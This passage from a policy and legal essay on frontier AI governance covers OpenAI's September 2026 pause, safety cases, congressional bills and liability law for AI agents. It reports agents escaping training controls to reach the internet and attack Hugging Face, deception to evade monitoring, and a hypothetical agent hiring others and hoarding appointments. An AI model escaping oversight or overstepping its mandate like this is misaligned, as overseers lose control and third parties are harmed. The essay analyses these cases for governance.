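### The pause of September 2026

OpenAI's autumn pause shows how a company plan works under pressure, although the danger was not institutional. The company had already paused some training for two weeks in the summer. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), its Preparedness Framework had committed it to pausing development if a model reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI then suspected that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach that threshold in cybersecurity. The company announced stronger controls on 18 August, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached the threshold.

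Those controls failed within five weeks. On 20 September, an agent that should have had no internet access during training sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused the training and testing of all its most capable models until 1 October.

OpenAI itself decided to pause, according to the company's explanation quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Under its Preparedness Framework, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects its advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. No outside body had to approve the pause or the restart.

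OpenAI published a technical report on 25 September, five days after the incident. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that the company's most capable models would stay off until it had strengthened its systems further. The article does not mention any notice to a regulator, but OpenAI could have given one without it becoming public, because California keeps incident reports confidential.

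California's SB 53 probably did not require an incident report, and New York's law was not yet in force. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the state definitions of an incident generally require actual harm, such as a death, an injury or a loss of property. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, though in California the deception must also show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that finds an unguarded route to a chatbot may not have deceived anyone. OpenAI did have to consider such evasion in its regular summaries for California.

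OpenAI also had to follow its published framework, but what that required is less clear because it has two documents. OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond the law, while the Governance Framework covers its legal obligations. Under the Governance Framework, OpenAI assesses the risks of models it has released, but only "in some cases" those of models it uses internally. California may find it harder to enforce a promise to pause that appears only in the Preparedness Framework.

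OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to outsiders. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that a model and its safeguards must now pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. Review before staff use matters because the versions employees use can access the internet, company messages and source code. The same article reports that OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

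The company can also stop a research model faster. In September its monitors detected the problem within 15 minutes, but people took about two and a half more hours to end the run, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A central system can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. But most of the September delay came before anyone gave the order, so the more important change is that work now stops automatically when monitors detect internet access.

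### Safety cases

OpenAI is also adopting safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that an activity is safe enough to continue. The aviation and nuclear power industries use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The paper describes full safety cases as a goal not yet reached.

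A safety case makes assumptions explicit, so that a reviewer can challenge them. Suppose a barrier fails in one training run out of 100, and monitors miss one escape in ten. If the two failures are independent, an unnoticed escape happens in

0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or one run in 1,000. If the same flaw can defeat both the barrier and the monitors, the true figure could be as high as one in 100. A reviewer would therefore look hardest at whether the safeguards share a weakness.

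OpenAI's argument in September assumed that the model could not reach the internet and that monitors would notice if it did. The first assumption was wrong, but the second held. A similar argument for a court-filing agent would have to assume how many claims the courts can handle, and nobody at an AI company is in a good position to check that.

The pause is evidence that a company will sometimes stop valuable work because of its own rules, and OpenAI probably acted faster than a regulator could have. But other companies can interpret their own evidence differently. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic argued that summer that it didn't need to pause, and cited a 186-page risk report. Anthropic may well have been right, but outsiders had to rely mostly on each company's own account.

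California has since turned to older laws. Its November complaint over OpenAI's escaped agents cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes on its first page. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

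| Proposal | Sponsors | Who tests the models | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | A developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, tests before internal use and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

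For unreleased models, it matters a great deal when each power applies. Approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, would have come too late for the September incident, which happened during training. Even the SAFE draft's tests before internal use would come after much of the training. But the draft's evaluators would already be inside the company, and the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt work. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, from July, also let the Secretary suspend a model's development, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*.

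These powers would do little for a benefits office overloaded by a million reasonable appeals, since the appeals may not come from a dangerous model that could be blocked. The draft bill that preceded the FRONTIER Act came slightly closer to covering this kind of harm. As the Future of Privacy Forum notes, its definition of catastrophic risk left out the "single incident" requirement, so many smaller losses could have counted together, but only if they were deaths, serious injuries or property damage.

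Under the SAFE draft, the regulator could require a developer to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would allow the regulator to ban fully automated AI research. Such a ban would keep AI companies dependent on some of their researchers, who could still object or refuse to work, as Google's employees did in 2018. The rule is meant to control AI development, but it would also preserve a human check on powerful companies.

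None of the three would override stronger state laws, a large change from the June draft. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed but harmful overall because it would have displaced so many state laws. California could therefore extend its own law to cover harm to courts or elections even if Congress left it out.

### An 18-month wait

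Most of the SAFE draft would take effect 18 months after it became law. At the doubling rates given earlier, agents would by then be able to finish tasks 12 to 32 times as long. If their limit was one working week when the draft became law, it would be about three to seven months when most of the draft took effect.

Sponsors must reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If the next Congress passed the SAFE draft in June 2027, most of its duties would begin in December 2028.

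A new regulator needs time mainly to set technical standards. It must write them, consult the public and hire people who can test frontier models, and rushed standards could force companies to spend money on tests that miss the main danger. Reporting could start within weeks, because companies already write risk reports for California and could send the same documents to a federal office. The SAFE draft's emergency orders would be available almost immediately, although officials without evaluators or regular reports might not know when to use them.

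The executive branch can move faster and start a policy within weeks, but the president can abandon it just as quickly. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's "SI Force", a task force on advanced AI, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. They also think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the approval process the administration already uses.

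### Company rules or binding ones

The main argument for flexible company rules is that nobody yet knows how to write good permanent ones. Andrew Freedman of the organisation Fathom, quoted by Capitol Releases, argues that AI changes too fast for lawmakers to write perfect rules and then leave them fixed. He prefers competing independent verifiers that are accountable for real-world results. OpenAI's experience partly supports this view. Its staff found and closed a gap in 11 days, while most of its Preparedness Framework dated from 2023 and already needed rewriting, as the company acknowledged in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A statute from 2023 would probably have become just as outdated and taken longer to fix.

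Verifiers have a conflict of interest if the companies they inspect also choose and pay them. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, and gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. A government could reduce the problem by assigning verifiers to companies and checking a sample of the verifiers' work.

In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told the Senate that AI companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. They argued that when openness is voluntary, companies decide how much to disclose, and they asked for mandatory government safety standards and mandatory independent audits.

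Competition is another argument, and some of the companies make it themselves. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February, it dropped a promise to halt training whenever its safeguards fell behind, partly because a company that stops alone may let less careful rivals set the pace of development. OpenAI also says a developer acting alone can fall behind, and it wants shared rules for everyone, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Its proposal does not specify where the first threshold would be or how a company would pass the check. Shared rules also benefit companies that can already meet them, so legislators have reason to examine whose methods become the standard.

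A law can be binding without specifying every technical detail. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recommends agreeing on safeguards now and strengthening them as capabilities grow. Congress could write the duties to test, report and stop into a statute, and let the regulator revise the tests each year. This would resemble the market rules described earlier, which require brokers to have working limits but let them adjust those limits to their own business.

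The case for binding rules is stronger for harm to institutions than for escaped agents. OpenAI had its own reasons to stop an agent that reached the internet, since an attack on another company could bring lawsuits and drive away customers. But if its assistant adds three weeks to the wait in a social court, the harm falls on the court and the claimants, and the users who filed the appeals may be satisfied with the product.

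## Legal responsibility when an AI agent acts on its own

Companies would have more reason to avoid overloading a court if people delayed by the backlog could sue them for damages. Such lawsuits wouldn't require a new regulator, but an AI agent can't be the defendant. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) note in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that AI systems, unlike companies, are not currently legal actors. A claimant therefore has to attribute an agent's actions to a person or company, which often depends on what somebody intended, knew or could have foreseen.

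### What a claimant has to prove

Negligence is the most general kind of claim. The claimant must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it and so caused her injury, according to *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for lawmakers by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A defendant who created an unreasonable and foreseeable risk of harm can be liable even without intending any harm.

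A US judge gave a well-known test of what is unreasonable in 1947, in a case about a runaway barge. A defendant should take a precaution if

*B* < *p* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *p* is the chance of harm without it and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose a firm can check its agent's filings for $500, and skipping the check carries a 2% chance of a $40,000 loss. The expected loss is $800, so the firm should check. But if $30,000 of that loss is time that strangers spend in a longer queue, which courts would probably not compensate, a court might count only $10,000. The expected loss falls to $200, and the firm can skip the check without being negligent.

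Product liability is usually strict, which means the claimant does not have to prove carelessness. She must still show that the product was defective and that the defect injured her or damaged her property. American courts disagree about whether software is a product. In claims about defective design, they often ask whether the maker could have foreseen the danger and avoided it.

Agency law holds principals responsible for what their agents do within the authority they were given, and employers responsible for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the principal or employer knew nothing about the particular act. But the doctrine assumes that the agent is a legal person. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, so an "AI agent" is not an agent in this sense.

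Software can make a binding contract for its user. Most US states have adopted a model law from 1999 under which two programs can agree on terms that no person has read. Deciding what happens when one program makes a mistake is harder. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a fault on a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange led to trades at about 250 times the market price. The exchange cancelled them, but Singapore's highest court ruled that it had no right to do so. The judges asked what the programmer of B2C2's trading software had known when he wrote it, and found that he had not set out to exploit a mistake. That test suits a program with fixed rules, but the programmer of an agent that devises its own offers may have had no relevant belief when writing it.

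Fraud and other deliberate wrongs require intent, which courts often infer from a defendant's conduct and circumstances. If an agent generates a false statement that nobody at the company knew about, a fraud claim may fail where a negligence claim would succeed.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy required passengers to apply before the flight, and it refused him the discount. According to *AB 316* (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2025), Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and that Moffatt should have followed its link to the correct policy.

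A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected both arguments in February 2024. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of its website less than another. Moffatt received C$812.02, of which about C$651 was compensation and the rest interest and fees.

The tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot told this customer. The decision doesn't bind other courts, though they may find it persuasive. The tribunal had little evidence about how the chatbot worked, so it did not decide how much testing would have been enough or whether a software supplier might share the blame. The chatbot only gave information, and Moffatt bought the ticket himself, so the tribunal did not need to consider software that acts on someone's behalf.

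### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an agent called the Assistant that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. It takes screenshots of the page on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its agents out of the store. Perplexity chose not to have the Assistant identify itself as an AI agent. Such identification would have let Amazon block it.

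Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under two anti-hacking laws, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar Californian law. In March 2026 a judge provisionally barred the Assistant from customers' accounts. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted that ban on 4 August. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Smith (2026) reasoned for the court that the customer is the person who accesses Amazon, because the federal law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without permission, the Assistant is "a tool, not a person", and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. Smith added that Amazon's reading could make ordinary customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity.

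The ruling holds only that Amazon is unlikely to win under these two laws on the present evidence. Smith expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, and whether it might count as accessing Amazon if it controlled the Assistant differently. Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a law firm's commentary, suggests that a more autonomous agent could lead to a different result. The opinion discusses the company's control over the agent rather than the agent's independence, but a company can control an agent that still makes some decisions on its own. Suppose a customer asks an agent to find her brother a birthday present, and it decides on its own to enter an online shop that has banned it. The customer did not know about the shop, and the developer did not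 choose it. Under the court's reasoning, the agent cannot be the one who accessed the shop's computers, so perhaps nobody accessed them intentionally.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt, leaving the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then changed its approach, filing an amended complaint in which it relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). It also began blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, with a notice that unauthorized agents violate the terms its customers accepted.

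Under its contract terms, Amazon can refuse service without suing, because a shop can choose whom it serves. A benefits office usually lacks that option because claimants have a right to a decision.

### California's AB 316

Air Canada could not make its argument in a Californian court today. The state's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant. They may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*, 2026). The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition narrow but targeted.

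AB 316 is narrow because it removes one defence and creates no new claim. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) points out that claimants must still prove every element of their case. Lawmakers knew of no defendant who had won with the defence they were banning.

A late amendment narrowed the law further. According to an earlier analysis quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in May 2025, defendants could be expected to argue that an AI had acted unforeseeably, and the bill was an attempt to rule out that argument. TechNet, an industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that the bill would exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The Senate then added a clause that lets defendants present evidence on causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The Children's Advocacy Institute (2025), which sponsored the bill, told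 the governor that the amendments had ended the opposition.

A defendant can therefore still use an agent's autonomy to support other arguments. If a landlord tells an agent to collect overdue rent and it frightens a tenant with a court order it invented, the landlord cannot defend himself by arguing that the agent acted on its own. He can still argue that no reasonable landlord would have expected it to do this, or that the developer was more to blame.

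His argument about foreseeability should weaken as agents' failures become better known, because courts generally ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, not its exact details. After Vaid's experiments, a company that lets its agents copy from a shared record of accepted work could hardly argue that their copying a cheat was unforeseeable. The law may work better as agents become more common, although the first victims of a new kind of failure would find it hardest to win their cases.

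### The European directives and the SAFE AI Act draft

The EU has no separate liability rules for AI agents, and the law firm Steptoe warns that responsibility may be hard to divide among companies in the supply chain. The new Product Liability Directive reduces this problem for some victims. An injured person can sue the maker of the finished product or of a defective component, such as the underlying model, and either may have to pay the full amount. The directive expressly covers software and AI, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

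The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. If a maker refuses to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is probably right. When courts judge whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning after release. A company that still controlled the software therefore can't escape liability just because its agent developed the fault later.

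But the directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, damaged property and lost data. It does not cover property or data used solely for work. A benefits office therefore cannot recover the cost of overtime. Someone whose benefits arrive late can claim only if the delay caused a medically recognised illness and they can trace that illness to a defect.

A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who had to prove fault under national law by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. The European Commission proposed both directives in September 2022 but withdrew this one in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Fault-based claims still depend on the law of each member state.

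In the United States, the SAFE AI Act discussion draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This fits the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped agents fairly well, but it poorly fits cases where agents flood an office with appeals. Those agents are doing what their users intended, and they aren't acting against the people waiting behind them in the queue.

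### Ten agents and a baker

A hypothetical case shows where each kind of claim would fail. A California city offers 2,000 free building inspections a month, and a new shop cannot open without one. A property manager tells its AI agent to get 300 flats inspected as soon as possible. A software firm built the agent using another company's model. The agent hires nine more agents from other firms through an online marketplace. Each of the ten agents books 200 appointments, several per flat in case one falls through, and together they take all 2,000 for the month.

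A baker and 1,500 other applicants get nothing that month. The baker opens late and loses $9,000 in profit, and the city spends $60,000 on overtime to clear the backlog.

| Doctrine | Claimant and defendant | Alleged breach | Loss claimed | Where the claim fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Baker against the property manager | It let its agent book without a limit | $9,000 | Courts rarely compensate strangers for purely financial loss |
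| Product liability | Baker against the software firm or the model company | The agent had no cap on bookings | $9,000 | Nobody was injured and no property was damaged |
| Agency | Baker against the property manager, for the hired agents | Any wrong the hired agents committed | $9,000 | Software cannot commit a legal wrong, and the firms behind it may be independent contractors |
| Contract | City against the property manager | It broke the booking site's terms | $60,000 | The terms may not limit bookings, and the baker is not a party to them |

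The rule on purely financial loss is the biggest obstacle to the baker's case. Most institutional damage is also purely financial. In 2019 the California Supreme Court applied the rule against businesses that had lost customers when a months-long gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes. The court worried that one accident could otherwise produce claims without any clear limit.

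The city would have trouble with a negligence claim too. In 1983 the Ninth Circuit refused to make a railway repay Flagstaff, Arizona, for what the city had spent on an emergency after a derailment. The court held that cities normally pay for public services out of taxes unless a statute provides otherwise.

Even if the baker could claim lost profit, she would have to show that the defendant's conduct caused it. If one of the ten agents had stayed away, 200 appointments would have been free for 1,501 people. If the city had handed them out at random, her chance of getting one would have been about 13%, far below the "more likely than not" standard that civil courts require. If all ten had stayed away, she would certainly have got one. Courts sometimes relax the test when several causes combine, but her case is much stronger if the property manager is legally responsible for every agent.

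AB 316 would help her here, because the manager could not avoid responsibility by arguing that its agent decided on its own to hire the others. The manager could still argue that nobody would have expected an inspection booking to involve nine hired agents. The software firm could blame the manager's vague instruction, and the model company could point out that it had supplied a general tool with no connection to inspections.

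The city might do better with a public nuisance claim, which is one of the claims California has brought against OpenAI. A public authority can ask for an order to stop the conduct without proving a financial loss of its own. But it must show substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the whole community shares, and a court might not accept that a prompt inspection is such a right.

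Now suppose that ten unrelated property managers each use one agent, and each agent books 200 appointments within the site's terms. The baker waits just as long, but no single party appointed all ten agents, so her claim fails against every manager. This version most closely resembles the flooding of government services.

### Strict liability with compulsory insurance

Gabriel Weil (2024), a law professor, argues that courts should treat training and using advanced AI as abnormally dangerous. Developers would then have to pay for the harm even if nobody proved they had been careless. They would also have to carry insurance, and insurers could charge careful companies less, as they do with careful drivers.

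The main objection is that AI losses may happen together, like the sales of the 100 traders who shared one model. An insurer that covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim, expects to pay $10 million a year. But if a single flaw in a shared model affects all the firms at once, the insurer instead faces a 1% chance each year of a $1 billion bill. Governments have handled similar risks. Since 1957, a US law has required nuclear operators to carry insurance and limited their total liability, and operators now also contribute to a shared fund after a major accident.

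TechNet objected that AB 316 could impose strict liability and invite frivolous lawsuits, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee replied that the bill did not change the basis of liability, but the objection would be stronger against a law that did. More lawsuits would also burden the courts. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, a full court day costs California about $10,500 in staff time, many times the amount Moffatt won.

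Even strict liability would not help the baker. She would not have to prove fault, but her loss would still be purely financial.

### Agent identity and registration

Chan and colleagues (2024) proposed that AI systems carry identifiers, so that people who deal with an agent can find out what it is and who is responsible for it. A public register could link each identifier to an owner and an insurer. With such a register, the city in the inspection case would have seen that all ten agents worked for one property manager and could have counted their bookings together.

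Identification also makes it easier to exclude agents, as the Amazon dispute shows. Amazon has launched its own AI agents, so it may have commercial reasons to keep out competitors. The Ninth Circuit thought that banning the Assistant would reduce consumer choice. People who use agents to deal with the state might also fear surveillance. One answer is to treat identifiers like car number plates, which anyone can see but only authorised bodies can trace to an owner. A law could also forbid public offices from rejecting a claim merely because an agent filed it.

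Dishonest operators might not register. A booking site could limit what unregistered software can do, but it would first have to recognise an agent that uses its owner's login and behaves like a person.

### AI that follows the law

Kolt and colleagues survey research on legal alignment, which means designing AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods. The most direct form would be for developers to make an agent obey the rules that would bind a person in the same position. An agent that markets a product, for example, would make no fraudulent claims, whether or not the law on fraud applied to it. Developers could also teach agents to apply unclear rules to new cases the way judges do.

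Many laws depend on intent, which has no agreed meaning for software, and an agent that works across borders may be subject to several countries' laws at once. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge both difficulties and present legal alignment as a lower bound that would complement regulation of companies.

A bigger problem is that without a limit on bookings, ten law-abiding agents could still take all 2,000 appointments. But legal alignment would make a new limit far more effective. If the city allowed one booking per flat, law-abiding agents would take 300 appointments even if the website failed to enforce the rule, leaving 1,700, enough for the baker and everyone else. A city could probably introduce such a limit within weeks.

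### Legal personhood

A more radical proposal is to let AI systems own money, sign contracts and appear in court, as companies do. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider giving the most autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons", and more than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea.

They mainly worried that manufacturers would use the new status to escape liability. The Senate Judiciary Committee cites a similar warning from the legal scholar Michael Duffy about people who profit from AI. If the property manager's agent were a legal person with $1,000 in its account, the baker might win her case and still be $8,000 short. Lawmakers could require every such agent to carry insurance, but they could just as well require its owner to carry it.

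Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein (2024) defend personhood for a different reason. They argue that advanced AI systems with their own goals would gain more from cooperating with people if the systems could own property and enforce contracts. Those rights would also let AI systems build up wealth independently, which could speed up the loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

A narrower option is to give AI systems legal duties without rights. Kolt and colleagues discuss proposals to amend the law to bind AI systems directly. An agent's breach could then count as a legal wrong, and its user could be liable for it as an employer is for an employee. That would remove one of the baker's obstacles, since the property manager could be liable for its agent's conduct even if the manager itself had been careful. She would still need a rule that the agent had broken and a court willing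 to compensate lost profit.
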